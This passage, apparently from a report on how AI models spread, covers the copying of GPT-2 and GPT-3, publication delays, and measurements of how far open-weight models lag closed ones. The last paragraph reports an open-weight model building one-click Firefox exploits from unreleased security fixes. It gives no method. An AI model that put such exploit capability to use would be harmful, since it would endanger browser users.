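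Much the same things sped up the copying of GPT-3 as had sped up copying in 2019. Rethink Priorities lists publicity about what GPT-3 could do, sponsored computing power, and open-source training tools, in that order. Cottier calls the tools part of a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of code, data and smaller models leads to the spread of the full model. Grover's training code had the same effect in 2019, leading to both OpenGPT-2 and GPT2-ML.

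The importance of publicity also suggests a weakness in how OpenAI withheld GPT-2. It announced the model with striking samples and a warning, which gave other people a specific model to copy and a reason to try. Cottier estimates that OpenAI later delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months, and that DeepMind kept Gopher unpublished for nine months longer than it needed to. He thinks both delays probably slowed the spread significantly. Keeping a model secret prevents outsiders from trying to copy it, but it also prevents them from studying its risks.

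### Open and closed models in 2025 and 2026

Since then the lag has shortened again. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability and compares the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. In October 2025 it found that open models were three months behind on average. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months.

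In that data, for example, Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 in November 2025. Five months later, in April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 152. The scores are uncertain, with a plausible range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, so the change in the lag from three months to four may mean nothing.

The gap is wider in some areas. The UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in the same area (*Open-weight models*).

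These figures resemble GPT-2's six months, but they measure something different. The Brown students copied an existing model, while Moonshot and its competitors design their own, and Epoch AI measures only how long an open model takes to match a closed model's earlier score. Students still face the barrier Cottier identified. The lag has shrunk because several companies that can afford frontier-scale training now choose to publish their weights.

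The delay also applies to more dangerous abilities than it did in 2019. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had built attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce.
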